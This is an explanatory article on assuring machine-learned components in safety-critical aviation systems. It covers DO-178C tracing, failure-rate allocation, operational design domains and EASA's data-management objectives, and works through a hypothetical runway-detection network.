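# Assuring AI components in safety-critical cyber-physical systems: training data and the limits of verification

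## Why learned components do not fit established safety engineering

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world. Examples include aircraft, cars, trains and power grids. Such a system is safety-critical if a failure can harm people, property or the environment, and mission-critical if a failure can defeat the system's purpose. Engineers used to write all the software in these systems by hand, but some of it now comes from machine learning. Developers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the examples closely enough. The finished model, usually a neural network, becomes part of the system and is called a learned component. Demand for learned components is strong in perception, because nobody knows how to write rules that pick a pedestrian out of an array of pixels.

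Before a safety-critical system enters service, its makers have to show that it is safe enough, and usually a regulator has to agree. They seek assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification serves the system's real purpose or, in the terms of the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), whether the engineers built the right system.

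A hypothetical small aircraft has a camera in its nose and a neural network that finds the runway in each picture, so that the autopilot can line up for landing. Verification might check that the network places the corners of the runway within five pixels of their true position. Validation would determine whether five pixels is accurate enough for landing.

### How engineers assure conventional software

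Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Going down the left side, they analyse what could go wrong, turn the results into safety requirements for the whole system, and break those into requirements for subsystems and then for pieces of software small enough to code. The code sits at the bottom. Going up the right side, they test each unit against its detailed requirement, then the assembled software, then the complete system against the top-level requirements, so that every requirement has a matching test at the same level. According to the National Academies, the aim is to find errors early, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found at the requirements stage.

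In civil aviation, the detailed rules for software come from DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The first version of the standard dates from 1982. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US regulator, the FAA, describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The number of objectives depends on the worst failure the software could cause. Level A software, which could cause a catastrophic failure, must meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have a minor effect, must meet 26, and Level E software, whose failure would not affect safety, has none.

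Much of the work consists of tracing requirements to code and back. Suppose the same aircraft has a conventional landing-gear warning. A system requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft is low with its wheels up. A software requirement makes this precise by specifying a warning whenever height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked. A programmer implements that condition in one line of code. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and to the tests that exercise it. The reviewer can also trace any line back to the requirement that justifies it. The standard requires such a justification for each line of embedded code, as *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

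DO-178C also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that the tests must make every decision evaluate to both true and false and show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Three tests do this for the gear warning: aircraft low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If tests based on the requirements don't execute some branch of the code, either the requirements or tests are incomplete or the code does something no requirement calls for.

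Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D it rests on two claims: the high-level software requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C and above add a tier of low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. Holloway and Graydon also found that the argument relies heavily on a separate safety process and sound system requirements, both of which are outside the standard. Engineers following DO-178C gather evidence of correctness, which counts as evidence of safety because the written requirements already specify what safety requires.

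Commercial jet travel has a good safety record, partly because of software assurance. By the National Academies' figures, at the 2022 level of risk a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. The basic unit is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

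output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) gives as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. For inputs 1 and 0.5, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 computes 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and outputs 1. For inputs 0.2 and 0.6, it computes 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7 and outputs 0.

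Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. ReLU's bend at zero makes the extra layers useful, because without an activation function any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. With ReLU, each neuron is on or off for a given input, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives the network a different linear formula.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and model size is usually measured by counting them. If the hypothetical runway detector takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and connects every pixel to each of 100 neurons, the first layer alone has 4,000,100 parameters. Real image networks need fewer parameters than this design would because they reuse the same weights across the image, but they still have millions or billions.

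Nobody chooses these numbers one by one. Developers choose the layout of the network and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For the runway detector the data would be pictures in which a person has marked the corners of the runway, and the loss could be the average squared distance between the marked corners and the computed ones. Then gradient descent takes over. For every parameter p, the algorithm works out how the loss L would change if p rose slightly, and moves p a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

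p ← p − η · ∂L/∂p

Here η sets the step size. The developers stop after many repetitions, and in nearly all work on certification they freeze the parameters before the component goes into service. Gradient descent often finds a good solution but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Even a network with zero loss on its training pictures, which is rare, is not guaranteed to perform well on new ones, as the National Academies point out.

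The loss is an average over the training pictures, so each picture slightly influences nearly every parameter. The final value of any one parameter is the combined result of all these influences, which is important for assurance.

### Where the method breaks

The trouble starts with the specification, at the top left of the V. A conventional component has a written functional specification, but for a learned component, the National Academies write, the specification is "a set of training examples". The NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that conventional assurance needs an actionable specification: a statement of what must be true after the program has run, given what was true before, precise enough to test against. In Goodloe's example, a developer may have many gigabytes of labelled photographs and still have no such statement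 of what a hummingbird is.

A set of examples is also an incomplete specification. A grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take more than 10 to the power of 96,000 different values, and ten million training pictures would cover essentially none of them. Almost all of those pictures are static that no camera will record. But nobody can write down a rule that separates the static from views of a runway, and measuring distance helps little, because in raw pixels every picture is far from every other. So developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. Safety depends on that assumption, according to the National Academies, and some algorithms have difficulty meeting it.

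Where the training data leave gaps, the model learns whatever lowers the loss. The same study describes a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Correct labels would not have prevented this, because the pictures left open whether "bear" meant the animal or its usual surroundings. Likewise, if every training picture for the hypothetical runway detector showed a runway with grass beside it, the detector could score well by finding the edge of the grass, and then fail at a desert airfield.

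Testing on pictures held back from the same collection would miss the fault, because grass borders the runways in those pictures too. If the data are the specification, a good score on held-back data amounts to verification. Validation includes checking whether the data resemble the airfields where the aircraft will land, and the score provides no evidence about that.

Learned components are hard to assure partly because their tasks are hard to specify. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the semantic gap. The paper attributes the gap to complex environments, complex systems and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A hand-written runway detector would face most of the same gap, and engineers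 often turn to learning because they cannot write the specification. Assurance is much easier when a specification exists. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can state what a learned version must do and test it.

Tracing, however, fails even for a component with an excellent specification. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, hold that it is practically impossible to map individual parameter values to the functions they serve, so DO-178C's tracing objectives cannot be met. A network's weights seem to fit the standard's category of parameter data item, a file of values, such as a configuration table, that changes what the software does without changing its code. But engineers must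 verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which is feasible for a small table but which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The difficulty with learned components is better explained by the statistical link between their requirements and implementation than by unpredictability. An engineer can repeat a test and get the same answer, yet find nothing in the design that explains why the answer should be right. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes the statistical explanation from an earlier aviation study, but also argues that DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour and that a neural network does not satisfy the assumption. This is too strong for a frozen network, which performs the same arithmetic on the same image every time. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025),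 written from inside the helicopter and avionics industry, states that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

On the right side of the V, engineers can still compute coverage measures, but the results mean very little. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with few branches, so processing a single image executes nearly all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Goodloe judges that counting activated neurons instead of lines of code does not help much, because that target is easy to reach and not very meaningful. Coverage analysis is meant partly to expose unintended behaviour, which in a network is encoded in the parameters.

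The order of work also differs. In the V-model, requirements come first, but developers of learned components typically collect some data, train, check how accuracy rises with the amount of data, and only then set a feasible accuracy target. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still lists the mismatch between this iterative process and aviation's phase-by-phase, document-centred one as a recurring challenge.

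In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, published a comparison of existing standards with the way developers build learned components. The American edition is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call AIR6988. The European edition is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE presented it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for learned components. According to the committee's later summary in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), existing standards presuppose a design that humans made for other humans to read, with source code that traces to functional requirements. In a learned component, a machine produces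 the low-level design from data, people cannot directly understand it, and it does not trace directly to functional needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This leaves room for keeping those methods and adding to them, as the committee has since tried to do in a draft standard.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to comply with the existing rules, but only for Level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the network's internals, and ordinary tests against the high-level requirements suffice. This is a sound reading of DO-178C, but it works because the standard does not require scrutiny of the internals of software whose failure would be minor. A detector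 that steers an aircraft towards the ground would be well above that level.

### What has to take the place of tracing

Without tracing, only the training process and the tests connect the requirements to the behaviour of the finished component. This creates two problems, which most research on assuring learned components addresses.

One is to show how the data affected the component's behaviour. The National Academies propose specifying a learned component by the amount of training data and the dimensions along which the data must vary. For the runway detector, these might be light, weather, runway surface and angle of approach. Engineers then need data assurance, which shows that the data used to train and test a component are fit for its safety requirements. But checking the data alone does not show what a network has learned from them. The bear pictures could have passed a check for correct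 labels and sharp images. Someone also has to find out which examples influenced a given output, and how a gap, an error or a deliberately planted example changed the network's behaviour.

The other problem is proving properties of models that keep growing. A proof that the detector's error stays below five pixels for every picture in a stated set would make tracing unnecessary for that property, because it would hold whatever the individual parameters meant. Such proofs exist for small networks. The two obstacles are that few properties can be stated exactly, which Goodloe regards as the bigger problem, and that proofs take a lot of computation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in a manageable time as the network grows. The National Academies conclude that formal methods do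 not scale to the large networks that handle camera images, and that verification of these networks has to rely on testing.

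## Setting the safety requirement and the operating conditions

To set the safety requirement for a learned component, engineers decide how often each kind of failure is acceptable in the whole aircraft or vehicle, and derive from that how often the component may be wrong. They also have to state the operating conditions in which these limits apply.

### From hazards to a failure rate

Aviation engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they identify how each function of the aircraft could fail and grade the effect on a scale from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), a circular on small aircraft, extends the assessment to hazards that arise when a system responds normally to unusual external conditions. Many failures of learned components are of this kind, because a network can misread an unusual image without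 malfunctioning.

If the hypothetical runway detector gives no guidance, or gives wrong guidance that another part of the system detects, the pilot takes over or climbs away and tries again. Undetected wrong guidance needs the strictest requirement because the autopilot could fly the aircraft into the ground short of the runway, which would be catastrophic. Radio landing aids have a similar requirement. ICAO's *Annex 10*, an international standard, expresses the integrity of an instrument landing system as the probability of not radiating false guidance signals.

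The grade depends on how people use the component. In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives the example of a camera-based landing system from the company Daedalean. While the system only displays guidance to a pilot, EASA treats its failures as hazardous at worst. EASA would consider more severe failures if the system were connected to an autopilot. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is Daedalean's own account of the system.

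Each grade then gets a maximum probability. For the smallest aircraft, the FAA started from accident records, which showed about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, which gave a target of one per 100,000 hours for all such failures together. The FAA assumed that an aircraft has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them:

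10⁻⁴ × 1/10 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

Larger aircraft have fewer fatal accidents per hour, so their limits are stricter.

| Severity of the failure | Limit per flight hour, small single-engine aircraft | Limit per flight hour, commuter aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

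These limits are approximate because they are based on an assumed ten failure conditions per aircraft. The FAA notes that aircraft with considerably more may need lower probabilities.

### The learned component's share

Suppose that undetected wrong guidance from the runway detector must occur less than once in 10 million landings. If a flight lasts an hour and ends in one landing, this requirement uses a tenth of the FAA's allowance for one catastrophic failure condition in a small aircraft, leaving the rest for other faults with the same effect, such as an error in the autopilot.

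The detector cannot meet this requirement alone, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. So the hypothetical aircraft also has an independent monitor, which compares the guidance with another source of position and misses 1 wrong output in 1,000. The detector's share follows by division:

P(undetected wrong guidance) = P(detector wrong) × P(monitor misses the error)

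10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³

The detector is therefore allowed one error in 10,000 landings, provided that it and the monitor fail independently. If the conditions that cause detector errors also make the monitor less reliable, the monitor will miss more than 1 in 1,000 of those errors, and the two failure rates can no longer simply be multiplied.

Designers can choose how to split the safety requirement between the detector and the monitor. If the monitor missed only 1 in 10,000 of the detector's errors, the detector could be wrong once in 1,000 landings. The National Academies describe a component's accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

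The requirement also depends on whether errors are counted per picture or per landing. If the camera takes ten pictures a second during the last minute of the approach, one landing involves 600 pictures. If each picture independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, about 6% of landings would include at least one. A filter that combines successive pictures can discard an isolated error, and EASA notes that Daedalean's system uses conventional filtering to stop error probabilities from accumulating over time. But successive pictures look alike, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. For the hypothetical detector, it would make sense to count a landing as wrong if the guidance stays outside its limits for longer than, say, one second.

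Giving software a failure rate departs from established practice. EASA explains that conventional safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. Engineers do not quantify the reliability of software and instead rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out. When the safety assessment of a learned component has to be quantitative, EASA wants developers to estimate conservatively, from measured performance, how often each kind of failure will occur, and to add a margin for worse performance on new inputs. EASA concedes that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

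Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety standards for industrial machinery set probability targets for safety functions but apply them only to random hardware faults. At the highest safety level, the target is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate that common image classifiers and similar models are wrong once in every 10 to 1,000 times, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

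George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, described an even wider gap in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). He said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems call for error rates of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. An accuracy of 97% means three errors in a hundred, which is 30 million times that rate. The comparison is rough, since researchers usually count errors per picture and aviation regulators count failures per flight hour, and it compares a component with a whole system. The hypothetical detector has a much easier target than one in a billion because it flies in a small aircraft and has a monitor behind it. A detector that got 97% of landings right would still be wrong 300 times as often as its target allows.

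### The operational design domain

A failure rate applies only under particular conditions. Pappas told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to achieve the safety they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work in every environment. Engineers record the restriction as the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to operate.

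EASA defines the operational domain as the conditions for which engineers design the whole system, given its intended use. It uses "operational design domain" only for the conditions that apply to the learned component and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The car industry, from which EASA adapted this term, applies it to the whole automated driving system, so its meaning depends on the source.

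The component needs its own definition of operating conditions because a description of the flight lacks the detail needed to guide training. For Daedalean's system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather as the main parameters of the operational domain. The component's domain adds at least the brightness and contrast of the picture. A pilot's manual can just specify daylight, but the same daylight can produce a dark or washed-out picture, depending on the camera.

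A list of ranges is not enough either, because the parameters depend on one another. On a typical approach at 3 degrees, an aircraft is about 105 metres up at 2 kilometres from the runway and 210 metres up at 4 kilometres. If the hypothetical detector's domain were defined only by ranges covering these heights and distances, it would also include an aircraft 210 metres up at 2 kilometres, which would be descending towards the runway at 6 degrees, far too steep. EASA therefore has developers state how the range of one parameter depends on the value of another, as well as how the values are distributed.

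The component's domain can be narrower than the system's. The hypothetical aircraft might be allowed to land in light rain although its detector was designed only for dry weather. The rest of the system must then recognise rain and provide safe guidance some other way. This is hard because, as the National Academies point out, the part that recognises rain may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes. In exceptional cases, developers make a range in the component's domain wider than the system needs to improve the component's performance.

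*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that both domains are central to EASA's approach but come without guidance on how to define them, and proposes a standard table format for doing so. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from data instead of the driving scenarios common in the car industry.

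According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines also require developers to show that they have covered the whole domain. Dividing each of the eight parameters listed for Daedalean's system into ten bands would already give 100 million combinations. Some of these are impossible, but more than eight parameters would be needed, since weather alone would need several.

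### Separate targets for separate scenarios

Within the domain, a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that the hypothetical detector is wrong once in 100,000 landings in ordinary light and once in 200 when a low sun shines into the camera, and that 1% of landings are into a low sun. The average is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00006

or about one wrong landing in 17,000. This meets the target of one in 10,000, yet a pilot landing into a low sun faces a risk 50 times the target. The average also depends on where people fly. At an airfield where 10% of landings are into a low sun, the same detector would be wrong about once in 2,000 landings and would miss the target.

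Ordinary training encourages this pattern because an algorithm can lower the average loss by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Errors increase because cases that were rare in training are common there. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high.

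Some errors also do more harm than others. On a clear day, the pilot of the hypothetical aircraft can see the runway and might correct nine out of ten wrong approaches. In mist, the pilot might see it too late to correct any. If an error rate of one in 10,000 landings is acceptable for the detector on a clear day, its rate in mist must be one in 100,000 to keep the risk equal.

Developers can build such differences into training. The National Academies suggest cost-sensitive learning, in which errors in severe scenarios add more to the loss, and training data designed to produce a different accuracy in each scenario. EASA has developers look for the parts of the domain where large errors cluster. They can then change the system's design or restrict its use there.

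Setting separate targets requires a list of scenarios, and the National Academies recommend starting the requirements phase with a scenario catalogue. The catalogue divides the operating conditions into a set of situations that should be exhaustive. For a self-driving car, these would include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto an expressway, with variations in weather, parked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Developers then write data requirements for each learned component in each scenario.

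### What resists specification

A catalogue divides the problem of specifying perception into parts but does not solve it. An engineer can require a detector to place the runway's corners within five pixels whenever a runway is in view, or a car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. The numbers are precise, but nobody can define a runway or a pedestrian in pixels, just as with Goodloe's hummingbird, so engineers can check these requirements only on pictures that someone has labelled.

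The operating conditions have the same weakness. Altitude can be measured, but "mist" and "hard-surface runway" are descriptions that people have to interpret. EASA accepts that some parameters need descriptive definitions, particularly for cameras, and has experts check whether they are correct and complete.

Open environments also contain things that nobody thought to list. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots in open work yards, where cyclists and many other moving objects cross their path. If the engineers do not know about a type of object, the robot may follow its specification exactly and still make the wrong evasive manoeuvre. Sometimes engineers can turn a hidden assumption into an operating condition. For example, a system that finds workers with an infrared camera relies on their body heat being visible through their clothes, so the manufacturer can restrict what they wear. This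 works only if someone has noticed the assumption and someone at the site can enforce the rule.

EASA calls an input that exposes an unnoticed assumption a "novelty". It lies within every listed range but would have been outside the domain if the developers had included another parameter. For example, a new solar farm beside a runway could reflect light into the hypothetical detector's camera while the height, distance, weather and average brightness were all within their limits. The missing parameter would be glare from the ground.

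Scenario catalogues can have the same gap, and it is hard to find in advance. The National Academies suggest that several teams write requirements independently. They treat good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because teams with similar training and experience can overlook the same things. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in all the ways that will matter. They want developers to keep detecting new situations in service, collect data on them and retrain the component.

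The error rate for landings in mist is still an average, so it could be low even if the rate for mist over a wet runway is high. Developers can make mist over a wet runway a separate scenario, but each new scenario needs its own target and evidence, and demonstrating a low error rate takes a very large number of tests.

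## Specifying, collecting and checking the data

Once engineers have defined the operating conditions, they turn them into written requirements for the data. They then collect and label examples, clean them, divide them into separate sets and measure how well the sets cover the operational design domain. A second team tests the finished component on data that its developers have not seen. Most of these steps resemble ordinary quality control, but measuring coverage is harder because nobody can list all the ways the world varies.

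### From operating conditions to data requirements

EASA has developers write the data requirements while they define the component's domain. The requirements cover where the data come from, how people label them, how accurate and detailed they must be, and how to protect them from corruption. They also specify how complete and representative each set must be, and how independent the sets must be of one another.

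For the hypothetical runway detector, one requirement might be that the data include approaches to at least 50 airfields in every kind of weather in the domain, filmed with the camera and mounting that the aircraft will carry. Another might be that people mark each corner of the runway to within one pixel, because a larger labelling error would use up too much of the detector's five-pixel error allowance. The requirements should also cover faults elsewhere in the aircraft, such as a cracked lens, which is a failure rather than an operating condition like raindrops on the lens. Unless another part of the system detects the crack and withholds the images, the detector will have to handle images taken through a cracked lens, so the developers need examples of them.

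Developers sometimes have to change the domain because of the data. If they can't get enough pictures of runways dusted with snow, they might exclude snow. The rest of the aircraft would then have to deal with snow, so EASA has developers pass such new requirements to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment.

Safety engineers commonly want data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data match the intended use, which a reviewer can test by comparing the cameras, airfields and approaches in the collection with those planned for service. Footage from an airliner's cockpit would probably fail, because its pilot sits much higher above the runway. Complete data include all the conditions in the domain and suitable combinations of them, so the reviewer counts the examples of each combination and looks for gaps. The pictures of bears would have failed this test if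 they included too few bears without snow.

Balance concerns the proportions within the collection. A collection with equal numbers of approaches in clear weather and in mist is balanced for weather, but it is incomplete if all the approaches in mist were at the same airfield. Data are accurate when their measurements and labels agree with reality. Labelling a random sample a second time gives an estimate of how often they do not.

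EASA's guidance turns these aims into eight data-management objectives. These objectives are general, so developers have to choose checks that suit their component. The checks in the right-hand column are examples for the hypothetical detector.

| Objective | What EASA asks of the developer | A possible check for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identify data sources and collect data that fit the domain | List the source of every approach and compare its conditions with the domain |
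| DM-02 | Make sure the labels meet the data requirements | Have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels |
| DM-03 | Define how to prepare the data | Review whether any step removes conditions that belong to the domain |
| DM-04 | Define and document cleaning and other pre-processing | Repeat the steps on the raw pictures and confirm that the results are identical |
| DM-05 | Document any conversion of the data into hand-designed features | None needed if the network works directly from pixels |
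| DM-06 | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets | Search for approaches that appear in more than one set |
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout the process | Count examples in each condition and trace random pictures back to the original files |
| DM-08 | Confirm at the end that the domain and the data sets were appropriate | Measure the test set's coverage again after any change to the domain |

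### Labelling and cleaning

Wrong labels in the test data limit how low an error rate anyone can measure. If people marked the corners badly in one of every 1,000 test landings, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong once in 1,000 landings, ten times the hypothetical target of one in 10,000. Someone would have to examine each apparent error by hand to find out whether the detector or the label was wrong.

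Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they don't show up in the score. On some runways the landing threshold, the line after which an aircraft may touch down, lies well beyond the start of the paved surface. If the labelling team always marked the start of the paving, the detector would learn to guide aircraft to a point short of the threshold. The test labels would contain the same mistake, so the detector would still score well. The labelling instructions therefore have to define exactly which point counts as a corner. Developers can also check runway labels independently, because surveyors have measured the runways' positions. They can use these measurements and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the corners should appear in a picture, then compare the result with the label.

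Krause and colleagues measured the effect of the labelling procedure in medical imaging. Three retinal specialists labelled the same images, first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. Using the settled labels reduced the same model's errors by 30%. Both sets of labels came from the same specialists, so greater expertise does not explain the improvement. A runway is easier to interpret than a retina, but in mist two people may well disagree about where it ends, in which case labels would be least reliable in some of the conditions that matter most.

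Cleaning can also damage the data. EASA's list of data errors includes those that people or tools introduce when they remove presumed outliers. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, defines an outlier as a data point outside the component's domain. An edge case is inside the domain but has a rare value of one parameter, and a corner case has rare values of at least two. Someone cleaning the runway pictures might delete those with severe glare because they look like camera faults, but they are edge cases if the domain includes landings into a low sun. Deleting them from the whole collection would leave the detector untrained for glare and remove the test pictures that could have revealed the problem.

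Filling in missing values is risky for a similar reason. EASA mentions replacing a missing value with the average of the others. If the recorded heights average 130 metres and the missing one belongs to a picture taken 500 metres from the runway, the completed record will place the aircraft at five times the normal approach height for that distance. Reviewers can catch this error if the domain definition includes how height depends on distance, as EASA recommends.

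### Keeping the test data separate

Developers use the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to compare versions of the model, and the test set to judge the result. "Validation" here does not have its usual engineering meaning. For safety-related uses, EASA's minimum is that the test set shares no data point with the other two, although the agency may accept some overlap when the consequences of failure are less serious.

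This minimum is too weak for video. The hypothetical aircraft takes 600 pictures during an approach, each almost identical to the one before. If a developer randomly assigned 80% of them to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test pictures would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Although no picture would be in both sets, the test would mostly measure how well the detector works on approaches it was trained on. Assigning each whole approach to one set is better, but it may not be enough, because two approaches to the same airfield share the same buildings, trees and runway markings. Keeping some airfields only for testing shows whether the detector works at a new airfield.

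Repeated use also makes a test set less independent. When the results are poor, developers correct or extend the training data and test again, so the test results begin to influence the design. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one, which is expensive if each set takes months of flying to collect.

A separate verification team helps to keep the verification data independent. The developers collect data to build a model that works, while the verification team looks for realistic situations where the model fails. The team has to hide its data from the developers. If they saw a picture that the detector got wrong, they could add it to the training set and end up with a model that handles that picture but still fails on others like it.

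The verification team concentrates on difficult conditions, such as a low sun over a wet runway. A set of difficult cases is good for finding faults but gives no direct estimate of how often the detector will fail in service. To estimate that rate, engineers need either a second set that reflects ordinary flying or a record of how common each difficult condition is.

### Counting combinations

EASA describes one way to measure completeness, which is to divide each parameter of the domain into bands and count the examples in every combination of bands. The hypothetical detector's domain might have eight parameters with four bands each.

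| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | under 1 km, 1–2 km, 2–3 km, 3–4 km |
| Sideways position | far left, near left, near right, far right |
| Time of day | early morning, late morning, afternoon, evening |
| Weather | clear, overcast, haze, mist |
| Direction of the sun | behind, left, right, ahead |
| Runway surface | new asphalt, worn asphalt, concrete, patched |
| Surface condition | dry, damp, wet, standing water |
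| Surroundings | grass, desert, town, water |

The eight factors, with four values each, make 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A few cannot occur, but the developers would still have to find examples of tens of thousands of them. A common compromise in software testing is to cover every pair of values instead. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, making 448 pairs. One picture covers 28 of these pairs because it has a value for every factor. At least 16 pictures are necessary, and 32 well-chosen ones are enough. EASA asks developers to confirm that they have evaluated performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", where ODD is the operational design domain.

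Pairwise coverage leaves most combinations of three or more factors untested. The eight factors have 56 × 64 = 3,584 combinations of three values, and each picture covers 56 of them. A set of 32 pictures can therefore cover at most 1,792, or half. It could include mist with a wet runway, mist with the sun ahead, and a wet runway with the sun ahead, but no picture with all three. If the detector fails only when sunlight reflected from the wet runway combines with sunlight scattered by the mist, testing on this set will not reveal the failure.

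In conventional software, pairwise testing works fairly well because many faults depend on only one or two settings. Engineers have less reason to rely on this with a neural network, whose output depends on the whole image. Pairwise coverage is still a useful minimum, since a pair of settings with no data is clear evidence of a gap. Engineers can then require three-way or fuller coverage for factors they expect to interact, such as weather, surface condition and the direction of the sun.

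Flying more will not fill the gaps quickly. Suppose each factor has one value that occurs in 5% of landings, and these rare values occur independently. 1,000 approaches would produce 600,000 pictures. About 50 of those approaches would have a particular rare value and two or three would have a particular pair, but most likely none would have a particular combination of three. Developers therefore have to seek out rare combinations deliberately or produce them artificially.

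Even examples of all 65,536 combinations would cover only the listed factors. If the developers had left the surroundings off the list, they could fill every remaining combination with runways beside grass. The measured coverage would be 100%, but the detector could still be finding the edge of the grass instead of the runway. EASA defines an input that exposes a missing parameter as a novelty, which describes the same weakness, but the definition helps only after someone has noticed such an input.

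Engineers can look for missing factors systematically. EASA's MLEAP report reproduces a classification of unusual situations for self-driving cars, arranged by how hard they are to detect. At the lowest level, some pixels are wrong because of dirt or overexposure. The next levels are changes in the whole scene's appearance, such as snow, then unfamiliar objects, then familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, and finally unusual sequences of events. One picture in the report combines several levels by showing people on cross-country skis crossing an icy, reflective road under a low winter sun.

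Applying the classification to the hypothetical detector reveals gaps in the table of eight factors. The table includes weather and light but not a truck parked on the runway. It also omits a truck that drives onto the runway during the descent, an event that a list of factors for single pictures cannot describe. Going through the levels may suggest factors the engineers had missed, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

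### Checking that the data are representative

Data are complete if they include every condition, and representative if they include each condition about as often as it occurs in service. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or average brightness. The chi-square test, for example, adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

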